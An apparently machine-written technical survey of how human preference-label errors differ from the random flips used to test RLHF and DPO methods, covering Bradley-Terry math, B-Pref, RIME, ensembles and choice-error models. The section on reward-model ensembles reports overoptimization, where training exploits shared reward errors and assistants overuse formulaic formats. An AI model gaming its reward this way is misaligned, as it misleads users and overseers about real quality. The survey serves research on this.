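# How real human preference errors differ from the random label flips used in benchmarks

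## Pairwise preference labels and what counts as an error

A preference label records which of two outputs from an AI system a judge chose. The outputs may be two answers to the same question, two summaries of an article or two clips of a simulated robot. Developers collect thousands of these labels and train the system to produce more of what people choose. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It suits tasks where people can recognise the better of two outputs but can't write down what makes an output good.

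Some preference labels are wrong, and researchers have proposed many training methods to cope with this. They usually test a method by taking labels they treat as correct and reversing a fixed share of them at random. But people's errors depend on the pair, the judge, the presentation and the incentives. This pattern may determine whether a method that works against random reversals also works on human labels.

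### From choices to scores

The modern method goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of a program playing an Atari game or moving a simulated robot, typically taking three to five seconds per pair. A neural network, the reward model, learned from their choices to score clips, and the program then trained to get higher scores. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of human feedback was enough for most of the tasks.

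A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, connects scores to choices. Write r(A) for the score of option A. Then

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, a judge chooses A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), about 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same 0.73, because only the difference matters. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

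Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual aim of RLHF, which is to raise the expected score while staying close to a reference model, normally the language model as it stood before this stage of training. A constant β sets the price of moving away. The language model that best meets this aim takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by exp(r/β) and rescales. Solving that relation for r gives

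r(answer) = β × log(new probability / reference probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term is the same for two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels from the Bradley–Terry formula, and the language model's own probabilities can replace the scores. If β = 0.5 and the model has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B since training began, the implied score difference is 0.5 × log 4, about 0.69, and the formula gives A a two-thirds probability of being preferred. In outline, DPO collects labelled pairs and then adjusts the language model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula.

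In both reward modelling and DPO, a label changes the scores in proportion to the probability the model currently gives to the option the judge rejected. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1. A label favouring A pushes the scores further apart with a weight of 0.1, and a label favouring B pushes them back with a weight of 0.9. These pushes balance when nine in ten labels favour A. With enough data, the model's probabilities therefore match the frequencies in the labels, whatever produced them, and a wrong label does the most damage where the model was most confident in the right answer.

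### The random flip

The simplest model of label error is the random flip, in which each pair's recorded label has the same probability e of being the opposite of the correct one. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) bases its method on this model, and *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls it the standard assumption for learning from noisy data.

Let p be the probability that the clean label favours A. A recorded label can favour A in two ways: the clean label favoured A and survived, with probability (1−e)p, or the clean label favoured B and flipped, with probability e(1−p). Adding the two gives

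observed probability = (1−e)p + e(1−p) = (1−2e)p + e

| Clean probability p | e = 0.1 | e = 0.2 | e = 0.4 | e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Every entry moves toward one half without crossing it because the observed distance from one half is (1−2e) times the clean distance, as subtracting one half from both sides of the formula shows. That factor is positive as long as e is below one half. At e = 0.6, a clean probability of 0.90 would become 0.42, and most labels would favour the wrong option.

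Liang and colleagues prove that a model trained to its optimum with DPO on flipped labels learns this shrunken probability. For a pair with p = 0.9 and e = 0.2, the learned score difference drops from about 2.2 to about 1.05, but A still scores higher. Given unlimited data, random flips make preferences look weaker but don't change the order of the options. With limited data, the order is harder to recover, since a lead of 58 to 42 takes many more labels to detect than a lead of 90 to 10.

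Christiano and colleagues had already built a constant error of this kind into their reward model. They assumed a 10% chance that a person answers uniformly at random, reasoning that human raters keep making some mistakes however large the difference between two clips. Half of these random answers are correct by chance, so the assumption amounts to a 5% flip rate.

Whether a preference label counts as an error depends on what it is compared with, and papers differ on this. Chowdhury and colleagues treat a clean label as a draw from the Bradley–Terry model, so a judge comparing options with scores of 2 and 1 picks the lower-scoring one 27% of the time before any labels are flipped. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) counts a label as noisy whenever it contradicts the order of the true scores. By that definition,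 the same unflipped labels already have a noise rate of 27%.

### Four things that people call noise

A label in a preference dataset can contradict a reference answer in several ways, and the reference answer is different in each. A judge comparing a short and a long answer to a programming question may prefer the short one but click on the long one. She may sincerely prefer an answer whose code does not run. She may choose the short answer on Monday and the long one on Thursday. Or she may like short answers when most other judges like long ones.

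A misplaced click is a slip against the labeler's own preference, so detecting it requires knowing that preference. This is easy in a simulation because the programmer wrote the reward function. Researchers using *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) can reverse a simulated teacher's choice one time in ten and know exactly which labels are slips, but nobody has such direct access to a person's preferences.

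*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) identified errors by having annotators review their own reasoning. Four annotators labeled 500 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote a reason for each label. At least a month later, they reviewed all the reasons, including their own, without names attached. A label counted as an error if no annotator who had given it stood by their own reason for it. The annotators stood by 1,712 of their 1,933 reasons, or 89%. Dropping the rest raised agreement between annotators from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 1 is perfect, so much of the disagreement was between labels they still stood by. Because the annotators had seen their colleagues' reasons by then, they may have retracted some labels because they were persuaded, not because they noticed a slip. The task also involved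 logic and reading, where it is clearer what counts as a mistake than it is in matters of taste.

Preferring code that does not run is an error against a checkable fact. The reference answer for this kind of error is a test or, where no test exists, an expert's label. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) sampled 32 answers to each prompt from a single model and scored them with automatic checks such as unit tests, assuming that an expert would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. A judge can make such errors without being careless. If a confident tone misled her once, it will probably mislead her again, and it may mislead her colleagues too, in which case neither repetition nor a majority vote will expose the error. An expert's label is a weaker reference than a test because it also reflects the expert's taste wherever the facts don't settle the choice.

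A preference label can count as an error when it differs from the same annotator's earlier answer. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) argue that researchers should report how often annotators agree with themselves, alongside the more familiar agreement between annotators. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared chatbot answers written with and without access to their personal details. Ten participants saw the same pairs again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden, and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). They were consistent in 74% of cases where they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better".

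Self-agreement of 68% corresponds to a label error rate of 20%, not 32%, if each person has a fixed preference and each answer flips independently at the same rate. With flip rate e, two answers agree with probability 1 − 2e(1−e), which is 68% when e is 20%. The same calculation gives about 15% for the "much better" pairs and 29% for the "slightly better" ones. The error rate seems to depend on the pair, though with ten people and 75 comparisons the difference could easily be chance.

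The calculation also assumes that the annotator had a fixed preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, doubt this for part of the data that developers train on. In a public dataset of ratings, they found one annotator who had scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a stock greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They examined 44 cases in which a person had rated identical content at least 15 points apart, and judged that in 25 of them the content gave no basis for a stable preference. Because they picked the cases for being inconsistent, these results don't measure how common the problem is, but they do show that a person can change a rating without departing from a fixed preference. Ghafouri and colleagues also point out that retesting can miss errors, since an annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "informative", when the developer meant something else,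 can answer consistently every time.

A judge who likes short answers when most others like long ones is in error when measured against the majority, even if she has reported her preference faithfully. In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), researchers read 100 disputed comparisons from each of two datasets and traced the disputes to causes such as the format of an answer, or whether and how a model should refuse a request. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses "noise" only for unwanted variation that obscures a true label, and treats disagreement rooted in belief and experience as signal. This rule is sensible, but applying it requires first deciding whether the task has one true label or one for each person. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a diagnostic for that decision.

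Preference labels alone are often not enough to tell whether a minority label is an error. Suppose 70% of the labels on a pair favour A over B. Seven in ten judges may prefer A while the other three prefer B, all ten may prefer A but have 30% of their labels flipped, or each judge may be torn and choose A 70% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model gives a score difference of about 0.85 in all three cases. A developer who changes the other 30% of labels to favour A repairs the data if those labels were flipped, but erases the minority's preferences if the judges disagree.

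Published noise rates are also ambiguous about what counts as an error. Gao and colleagues put the share of noisy labels in preference training at 20–40%, a range that pools the choices of crowd workers, AI judges and reward models. Liang and colleagues cite the same range to justify their method. A benchmark with e = 0.3 falls within this range, but its errors don't necessarily resemble the ones in those labels.

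### When the error rate varies from pair to pair

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, write the flip formula with an error rate e(A,B) that can differ for every pair:

observed probability = (1 − 2e(A,B))p + e(A,B)

If the error rate e(A,B) is the same for every pair, the errors are random flips. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) calls a rate that varies with the pair a "much more natural" assumption for human data.

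The change matters because an average error rate below one half no longer guarantees that the labels favor the better option on every pair. Suppose there are 300 pairs, each with a clean probability of 0.9 for the better option. With e = 0.2 everywhere, the observed probability is 0.74, so the better option is still favored on every pair. Now suppose e = 0.6 on 100 pairs, perhaps those where the worse answer is longer and looks more thorough, and e = 0 on the other 200. The average is still 0.2, but the observed probability on the 100 affected pairs is 0.42, and collecting more labels only strengthens the evidence for the wrong order. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) makes a related distinction between random disagreement among annotators and systematic disagreement that a model can learn. When the systematic disagreement comes from labeling errors, the model learns those errors.

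Errors that follow a pattern are not necessarily more harmful than random flips, and the experimental evidence is mixed. Gao and colleagues trained language models on three types of simulated noise and found that, at equal rates, the types did about equal damage. One type was random flips. In the other two, errors were more frequent when the true scores of the two answers were closer, but the better answer was always more likely to be chosen, so the experiment did not test errors that make the worse answer the more likely choice. Li and colleagues, working with simulated robots, made errors depend on features of the clips being compared. In some settings, a leading method for filtering out random flips did markedly worse on these errors than on random flips, and in most settings methods with no filter could outperform it.

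## The errors that benchmarks inject and the robustness claims built on them

The researchers who introduced modern RLHF already allowed for careless answers, but only in the model that learned from the labels. Christiano and colleagues built in a 10% chance of a random answer, the equivalent of a 5% flip rate. If P is the Bradley–Terry probability of choosing A, their reward model therefore predicts

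observed probability = 0.9P + 0.05

Even when one clip is far better, the predicted probability of choosing it never exceeds 0.95.

The cap limits how far a stray label on a clear pair can move the scores. Suppose P is 0.99 and a judge records a preference for B. Under the plain Bradley–Terry model, that label pulls the scores toward B with a weight of 0.99. With the cap, the weight falls to about 0.15, because a random answer now explains the label better than a change in the scores. On a close pair with P = 0.6, the weight drops only from 0.60 to 0.53.

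Except in ties, Christiano and colleagues' simulated judge always chose the clip with more true reward, so it made no such errors. Later studies of simulated robots copied this judge.

### B-Pref's six teachers

Lee and colleagues considered perfect judges unrealistic and wrote a program, SimTeacher, that can make several kinds of error. It labels pairs of short clips from tasks in which the programmer has defined the true reward at every moment. For each pair, it works through four steps:

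1. Add up the true reward in each clip. If neither total reaches a skip threshold, discard the pair.
2. If the totals differ by less than an equality threshold, record a tie.
3. Otherwise, choose a clip with the Bradley–Terry formula, after multiplying each total by a constant β. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and as β grows without limit the higher total always wins. A second constant, γ, discounts the earlier part of each clip, so that reward received t steps before the end counts γ^t times its full value.
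4. Reverse the choice with probability e.

The benchmark's six teachers are this program with different settings. Oracle has unlimited β, γ = 1, e = 0 and both thresholds at zero, and each of the other five changes one of these settings.

| Teacher | Setting changed | Effect on the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | None | The higher total always wins |
| Stoc | β = 1 | Errors are common on close pairs and rare on clear ones |
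| Mistake | e = 0.1 | One label in ten is wrong, on close and clear pairs alike |
| Skip | Skip threshold above 0 | Pairs of two poor clips drop out |
| Equal | Equality threshold above 0 | Close pairs become ties |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | The end of a clip counts most |

Stoc mislabels a pair 27% of the time when its totals differ by 1, and less than 1% of the time when they differ by 5. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes Stoc as unbiased but noisy on close comparisons, whereas Mistake also corrupts the easy ones and so produces labels that no reward function can explain.

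Myopic comes closest to a persistent human bias. It counts reward received ten steps before the end of a clip at 35% of its value, and reward twenty steps before the end at 12%. If one robot walks well and stumbles at the end, while another stumbles early and recovers, Myopic can choose the worse clip every time. B-Pref therefore included structured errors in 2021, including a kind that can reverse preferences.

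Lee and colleagues ran two training algorithms with these teachers on two walking tasks and two tasks for a robot arm. Both algorithms did fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal, but often poorly with Mistake and Stoc. With a four-legged robot, labels from Skip and Equal were more useful than Oracle's. Lee and colleagues warned that any single teacher might not match how people behave, and suggested combining the teachers.

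### RIME and the Mistake teacher

Later work on robustness relied heavily on the Mistake teacher. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) chose it for *RIME* because it had done so much damage in B-Pref, reasoning that a solution to a hard problem should adapt easily to simpler ones. That reasoning works if the other errors are milder versions of the same problem, but some, such as Myopic's repeated reversals, may be a different problem.

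RIME tries to find wrong labels by comparing them with the reward model's predictions. It gives each label a surprise score, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the recorded choice. A choice assigned a probability of 1 scores 0, and one assigned a probability of 0.1 scores about 2.3.

If no correct label scores above 0.1, the reward model must give the correct option a probability of at least exp(−0.1), or 0.905, on every pair. The other option then gets at most 0.095, so a reversed label scores at least 2.35. RIME estimates this upper limit on correct labels' scores from the labels it trusted in its previous update, derives a threshold from it and adds a margin that shrinks during training. It trains on labels below the threshold and sets aside those above it. If a label scores above 6.9, meaning the model gave the recorded choice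 a probability below 0.001, RIME reverses the label and trains on the result.

The calculation assumes that the reward model already fits the correct labels. Early in training it doesn't, so the filter may discard good labels and leave the model to learn from the rest. To reduce this risk, Cheng and colleagues first train the reward model to give high scores to unfamiliar situations, which the robot is already seeking out in an initial phase of exploration. This gives the filter a better starting point, but it does not help if the wrong labels follow a pattern that the reward model can learn, because the correct labels may then be the ones that disagree with the model's predictions.

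Cheng and colleagues compared RIME with four other methods on six tasks, at five flip rates up to 30%. PEBBLE, the algorithm they built RIME on, was the strongest of the four overall. The scores below are averages over the five rates.

| Task | Measure | PEBBLE | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | Total reward | 692 | 838 |
| Cheetah | Total reward | 605 | 602 |
| Quadruped | Total reward | 209 | 416 |
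| Button Press | Success rate | 50% | 86% |
| Sweep Into | Success rate | 19% | 52% |
| Hammer | Success rate | 26% | 42% |

RIME's advantage is large on most tasks, but wrong labels still lower its performance despite the filter. With the same number of labels, raising the flip rate from 10% to 30% cut RIME's reward on Walker from 909 to 493 and its success rate on Button Press from 99.9% to 39%. Doubling the number of labels at the 30% rate raised these to 741 and 80%.

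RIME was also tested with the Oracle, Skip, Equal and Myopic teachers on four of the tasks, and it had the best average on each. These tests left out Stoc. The Myopic results are weak evidence of resistance to bias, because Myopic hardly hurt PEBBLE, the unprotected algorithm, on most tasks. On Quadruped, PEBBLE scored 620 with Oracle and 623 with Myopic, although on Walker its score fell from 877 to 763.

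The best evidence that RIME can cope with human errors comes from a small test in which five students who knew nothing about robotics compared clips of a one-legged robot learning to backflip. Nearly 40% of their labels contradicted a reward function that experts had written, yet RIME learned to do consecutive backflips from 100 labels and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. The test covered only one task, and some of the "errors" may reflect different ideas of a good backflip. Cheng and colleagues say that the gap between B-Pref's errors and real ones needs more study.

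### Does the type of error matter?

Gao and colleagues varied both the rate and the type of error in a study of language models. They used two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and giving helpful replies in a dialogue. For each prompt, a model with 770 million parameters wrote eight answers, which they grouped into four pairs. A reward model with 11 billion parameters supplied the true scores, and three simulated judges labeled the pairs:

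- The random judge makes random flips.
- The stochastic judge follows the Bradley–Terry formula after dividing the score difference by a temperature, and a higher temperature produces more errors.
- The Gaussian judge adds normally distributed noise to each answer's true score and picks the answer with the higher result.

Gao and colleagues tuned each judge to noise rates from 5% to 50% and trained the language model on the labels with DPO. They then counted how often the model's answers after this training had higher true scores than its answers before.

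When the noise rate was below 30%, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points, but above 40% it lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. The abstract reports only the 30-point drop, which makes preference training sound far more fragile than it was at moderate noise rates. The trained model still won more than half of the comparisons at 45% noise. It won fewer than half at 50%, so training on completely random labels made the model worse.

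Random flips at rate e multiply a preference's distance from one half by 1 − 2e, which may explain why the losses speed up as noise increases. Going from 10% to 20% noise lowers this factor from 0.8 to 0.6, which removes a quarter of the remaining signal. Going from 40% to 50% lowers it from 0.2 to zero, which removes all the remaining signal.

Gao and colleagues compared errors that ignore the difference between the true scores with errors that depend on it, which supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that the rate of error matters and the type does not. They based that conclusion on three judges that did similar damage at equal noise rates, but two of the three are almost the same. Both make more errors as the true scores get closer, and the logistic and normal curves behind them have nearly the same shape. On the summarisation task, the Gaussian judge needed a noise setting 1.6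 to 1.75 times the stochastic judge's temperature to reach the same noise rate, across rates from 5% to 45%. One would expect such a nearly constant ratio from two versions of one curve.

None of the judges tied errors to a feature such as length or tone. The Gaussian judge's noise was unrelated to the text, and each answer appeared in only one pair, so an inflated score could not favor the same answer across many comparisons. A model therefore could not learn anything from these errors that would carry over to new answers.

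Even in this study, the type of error affected whether a remedy worked. Gao and colleagues tried dropping pairs on which the correct choice was uncertain according to the Bradley–Terry formula. This did not help against random flips, which are equally common on close and clear pairs. It consistently helped with the other two judges, even when it removed more than half of the data, because their errors cluster on the close pairs that it drops. However, the filter calculated its confidence from the true scores, which gave it an unrealistic advantage. Stronger regularisation, meaning a heavier penalty for moving away from the original model or randomly switching off more of the network's units during training, generally did not help.

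### Reward-model ensembles with a quarter of labels wrong

Wrong labels can do further harm when a system searches for answers that its reward model scores highly. The answers improve at first, but later their scores may keep rising while their true quality falls, which researchers call overoptimization. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested whether combining several reward models could prevent this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*.

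They trained five reward models on the same labels, each from a different random starting state, and combined their scores in three ways: taking the mean, taking the lowest score, and taking the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance of the scores.

Suppose the five models give one answer scores of 8, 3, 3, 3 and 3, and give another answer 3.5 each. The first answer ranks higher by mean score, 4 to 3.5, because of a single high score. The second ranks higher by lowest score, 3.5 to 3. It also ranks higher under the variance method. The first answer's scores have a variance of 4, so a penalty of half the variance lowers its mean from 4 to 2, while the second stays at 3.5.

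Coste and colleagues used a large reward model from AlpacaFarm, a simulator of human feedback, as the source of true scores. They ran their tests with its correct labels and again with 25% of the labels wrong. In one test, the language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to a prompt and the ensemble picked the one it scored highest. With correct labels, the ensembles improved the chosen answer's true score by up to about 30% over single reward models, and with wrong labels by up to about 75%. With wrong labels, the mean still led to overoptimization, but the two cautious methods showed none. When they used the ensemble to train the language model by reinforcement learning, the cautious methods also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which lowered its performance considerably.

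They chose 25% because human annotators often disagree about a quarter of the time or more. But if every pair has one correct answer, 25% disagreement implies an error rate of only about 15%, by the calculation applied earlier to repeated answers. An error rate of 25% would produce disagreement on 37.5% of pairs, which is within the range that Coste and colleagues cite for human annotators.

The way they injected the errors is a bigger limitation. Taking the lowest score works only if at least one of the five models does not overrate the answer, and the variance penalty works only if the models disagree. If people regularly choose the more confident-sounding answer, all five models can learn to overrate confidence and agree about it. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that ensembles did better than single reward models, but that training still exploited errors all the members shared. Assistants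 trained for helpfulness, for example, overused formulaic answer formats.

### What papers from 2025 and 2026 inject

Random flips remained the usual test in 2025 and 2026. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) flips 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels in three public datasets, and *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) covers the same range. In work on simulated robots, *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) similarly tests label error rates from 0% to 40% and reports stable results up to 20%.

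Sources agree less about which rate is realistic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents noise as a single flip probability and puts it between 5% and 20% for most real annotation, while *PORT* (2026) cites the familiar 20–40%.

Tests on public datasets add random flips to labels that already contain errors. If 25% of the original labels are wrong, flipping 20% of all labels at random raises the error rate to 35% rather than 45%, because some flips correct existing errors. A benchmark's "0%" condition therefore contains an unknown amount of noise, and its "20%" condition mixes random flips with the original judges' errors. Comparing the two conditions measures only the effect of the added flips.

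The effect of random label flips can be small. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025), flipping 40% of the labels lowered plain DPO's win rate from 84.5% to 79.6% on Anthropic's dialogue data, and from 60.3% to 55.5% on UltraFeedback, whose labels come from language models. At the same flip rate, the corrected loss of Chowdhury and colleagues reached 79.7% and 55.2%, about the same as plain DPO, although they had reported that their method did significantly better. When an unprotected method loses only about five points, a protected one has little room to show an advantage. The best method in the dialogue test led plain DPO by 2.5 points.

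*TPMM-DPO* (2026), which merges successive versions of a model during repeated rounds of DPO, reports a win rate of 58.9% at a noise ratio of 0.3, against 53.2% for standard DPO. At ratios of 0.5 and 0.7, it reports results comparable to or slightly better than DPO's. If those ratios are flip probabilities, the labels contain no information about quality at 0.5 and mostly favour the worse answer at 0.7. A method that still does well at those ratios is relying on something other than the labels, such as staying close to its starting point.

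One method in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* gets the best results at every flip rate by using a separate reward model that never sees the flipped labels. This is a good defence against injected flips, but how well it works against human bias depends on the separate model's training data, because a reward model trained on similar human choices could share the bias.

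Some recent papers inject errors other than random flips. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) gives less weight to pairs whose score difference is fragile under small changes to the model. It tests this method on random flips and on flips that depend on answer length, which create a bias toward short answers. On both, the method was better than specialised noise-robust methods at predicting which answer is better. The length test differs meaningfully from the usual practice because a model can learn that bias and apply it to new answers. A further robustness test, on the model and dataset from the main experiments, used only random flips, at a rate of 20%.

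Accuracy at predicting preferences can also be a misleading measure of robustness. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) trained models on labels showing which of two preferences was stronger. When the paper replaced those labels with random ones, one version of the method predicted preferences slightly more accurately but wrote worse answers.

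Other papers replace random flips with different kinds of error. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) adds Gaussian noise to numerical ratings. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) alter 16% or 28% of the labels. They draw each error from one of B-Pref's five imperfect teachers, which they adapt to judge single clips as good or bad. This mixture is closer to what Lee and colleagues had suggested, but the type of error is still random for each label, so no simulated user is consistently myopic.

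*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) assumes an attacker who picks the label flips that best steer the model toward a chosen target. The paper contrasts these attacks with annotation errors, which it treats as random. Human errors may well fall between random flips and deliberate attacks, since they can follow a pattern that nobody designed to cause harm.

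### The claims to test

1. Flipped labels make the learned preferences weaker but leave the order of the options unchanged, as follows from a theorem by Liang and colleagues.
2. The noise rate determines how much damage errors do, and the type of error does not matter (Gao and colleagues).
3. Preference training loses little at noise rates below 30% and is still worthwhile at 45% (Gao and colleagues).
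4. A developer who knows the flip rate can correct the training loss for it and recover what clean labels would have taught (Chowdhury and colleagues).
5. Dropping the pairs on which the correct choice is least certain reduces the harm from errors that cluster on close comparisons (Gao and colleagues).
6. A filter that removes or reverses labels contradicting the reward model protects training, including training on labels from non-experts (Cheng and colleagues).
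7. An ensemble that scores answers cautiously prevents overoptimization even when a quarter of the labels are wrong (Coste and colleagues).
8. Giving less weight to fragile pairs protects against both random and length-dependent errors, without any model of the noise (*Learning Where It Matters*).
9. A method that does well with several simulated teachers is likely to do well with real people (Cheng and colleagues).

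## Mathematical models of choice error and how to tell them apart

Psychologists and economists modelled inconsistent choices long before anyone trained an AI system on them. Many of their experiments use gambles, also called lotteries, such as a 50% chance of €20. People who face the same two gambles twice often switch their choice, so researchers need a model of how choices depart from preferences as well as a theory of the preferences themselves. Most of the literature draws on four such models of error. The random flips in AI benchmarks follow the simplest one, and the simulated errors that cluster on close pairs follow another.

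In these models, u(A) is the value a judge puts on option A. If she always overrates long answers, that bias is part of u(A), and the models count her choice of a long, bad answer as correct. They describe how choices scatter around a valuation, so a bias in the valuation itself has to be modelled separately.

### Constant error

Camerer and Harless (1994), in *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories*, wanted to compare theories of how people choose between gambles. Earlier tests had mostly counted the choices that fit each theory and ignored any pattern in the rest. Using all the data required an assumption about errors, and they made the simplest one: a person has a fixed order of preference and contradicts it with the same probability e on every pair. If she prefers A to B, then

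P(A over B) = 1 − e

The random flip model describes someone who would choose the same way every time if their choices weren't sometimes flipped at random. Economists often write this as a tremble, a random choice made with some fixed probability. Christiano and colleagues used this form.

Carbone and Hey (1999), in *Which Error Story is Best?*, show what the assumption does when a researcher fits it to data. Suppose a person makes N choices and a proposed preference order contradicts m of them. The logarithm of the probability of her choices is

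(N − m) ln(1 − e) + m ln e

which is highest at e = m/N. The best-fitting order is therefore the one that contradicts the fewest choices. Ten contradictions in 100 choices count the same whether they fall on close pairs or on pairs where one gamble is far better, so the model fails if errors turn out to be more common on some pairs than on others. Butler, Isoni and Loomes (2012), in *Testing the 'standard' model of stochastic choice under risk*, consider it inadequate in most circumstances for that reason.

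### Errors that depend on the value gap

In a Fechnerian model, named after the nineteenth-century psychologist Gustav Fechner, errors become rarer as the value gap grows:

P(A over B) = F(u(A) − u(B))

F can be any increasing function with F(−x) = 1 − F(x), which makes F(0) one half. *Modelling Noise and Imprecision in Individual Decisions* (Loomes, Pinto-Prades and colleagues, 2010) describes the mechanism behind F. Each time a person considers an option, she perceives its value plus random noise, and she picks whichever option looks better at that moment. She picks the worse option when the noise favors it by more than the difference in value.

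Louis Thurstone proposed normally distributed noise in 1927. If the noise on each option is independent and has standard deviation σ, the noise on the difference has standard deviation σ√2, and

P(A over B) = Φ((u(A) − u(B)) / (σ√2))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

Duncan Luce reached the logistic version in 1959 from a different starting point. He gave each option a positive weight w and assumed that people choose each option in proportion to its weight among those on offer. Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastically more risk averse*, sets out the algebra that turns this rule into a Fechnerian model for two options:

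P(A over B) = w(A) / (w(A) + w(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ln w(A) − ln w(B))))

With r(A) = ln w(A), this is the Bradley–Terry formula, so the two models coincide on pairs.

How a researcher sets the weights can change the conclusions. If the weight is the value itself, values of 2 and 1 give the higher-valued option a 2/3 probability of being chosen, and so do values of 200 and 100. If the weight is the exponential of the value, 2 and 1 give 0.73, while 200 and 100 give near certainty. Wilcox points out in *Predicting Risky Choices Out-of-Context* that experimenters' well-known inference that people become relatively more risk-averse as stakes rise depends on using the value itself as the weight. With exponential weights, larger value gaps could produce broadly the same data without any change in risk aversion.

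The normal and logistic versions are hard to tell apart because they make similar predictions. Suppose a judge chooses A over B 80% of the time, and B over C 80% of the time. In the logistic version, each pair has odds of 4 to 1, which multiply to 16 to 1 for A over C, or 94.1%. In the normal version, 80% corresponds to a gap of 0.84 standard deviations, and doubling that gap gives 95.4% for A over C.

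Both versions put the third probability above 0.80 because value gaps add up. Every Fechnerian model therefore satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if a judge chooses A over B and B over C, each with probability at least one half, her probability of choosing A over C is at least the larger of those two probabilities. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that she choose A over C at least half the time. Constant error also satisfies the strong condition, but only with equality, because all three probabilities are 1 − e. It fails a stricter definition that requires the third probability to be higher than the other two.

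### More than two options

Luce's rule also covers choices among more than two options, which the Bradley–Terry formula does not. Under Luce's rule, the probability of choosing A divided by the probability of choosing B is w(A)/w(B), so adding or removing a third option leaves the odds between A and B unchanged. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

The standard counterexample involves a commuter who takes her car half the time and a red bus half the time, so the two options have equal weights. A company then introduces a blue bus on the same route, identical except for its colour, which she doesn't care about. Given only the car and either bus, she would still choose the car half the time, so all three weights are equal and Luce's rule predicts that she will take each option a third of the time. But the new bus gives her no reason to drive less, so she should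 still drive half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) note that the economist Gérard Debreu anticipated this failure in 1960, a year after Luce's book appeared.

In this example, every pairwise probability is one half, which fits Luce's model perfectly. Data on pairs therefore can't show whether the model will hold for larger sets. Inferring pairwise preferences from choices among larger sets can also mislead. Over 120 mornings, the commuter takes the car 60 times and each bus 30 times. If each choice is converted into labels in which the chosen option beats every rejected one, the car beats the red bus 60 times and loses to it 30 times. The labels show a two-to-one preference for the car, whereas a direct comparison would show an even split. The same distortion could arise when a judge picks the best of several AI answers and two of them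 are near copies.

### Options that are easy to compare

Similarity can also affect choices between just two options. In an example from the statistician Leonard Savage, a child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shopkeeper brings out a second bicycle, identical to the first but with a bell. The child immediately picks it over the first bicycle, but still can't decide between it and the pony.

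Suppose a child always chooses a bicycle with a bell over a plain one, and chooses the plain one over a pony half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity then requires the child to choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony every time. No Fechnerian model can describe a child who sometimes chooses the pony instead, because such a model gives the plain bicycle and the pony equal utility, so adding the bell must have the same effect against either one.

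He and Natenzon, in *Moderate Utility*, study a formula that can, which Henry Halff proposed in 1976:

P(A over B) = F((u(A) − u(B)) / d(A,B))

Here d(A,B) is the distance between the options, or how different they are. It is the same in both directions and positive for distinct options, and it obeys the triangle inequality, which means the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. The bell adds little value, but the bicycles are so similar that the ratio is large. The pony is very different from both bicycles, so the ratio stays small.

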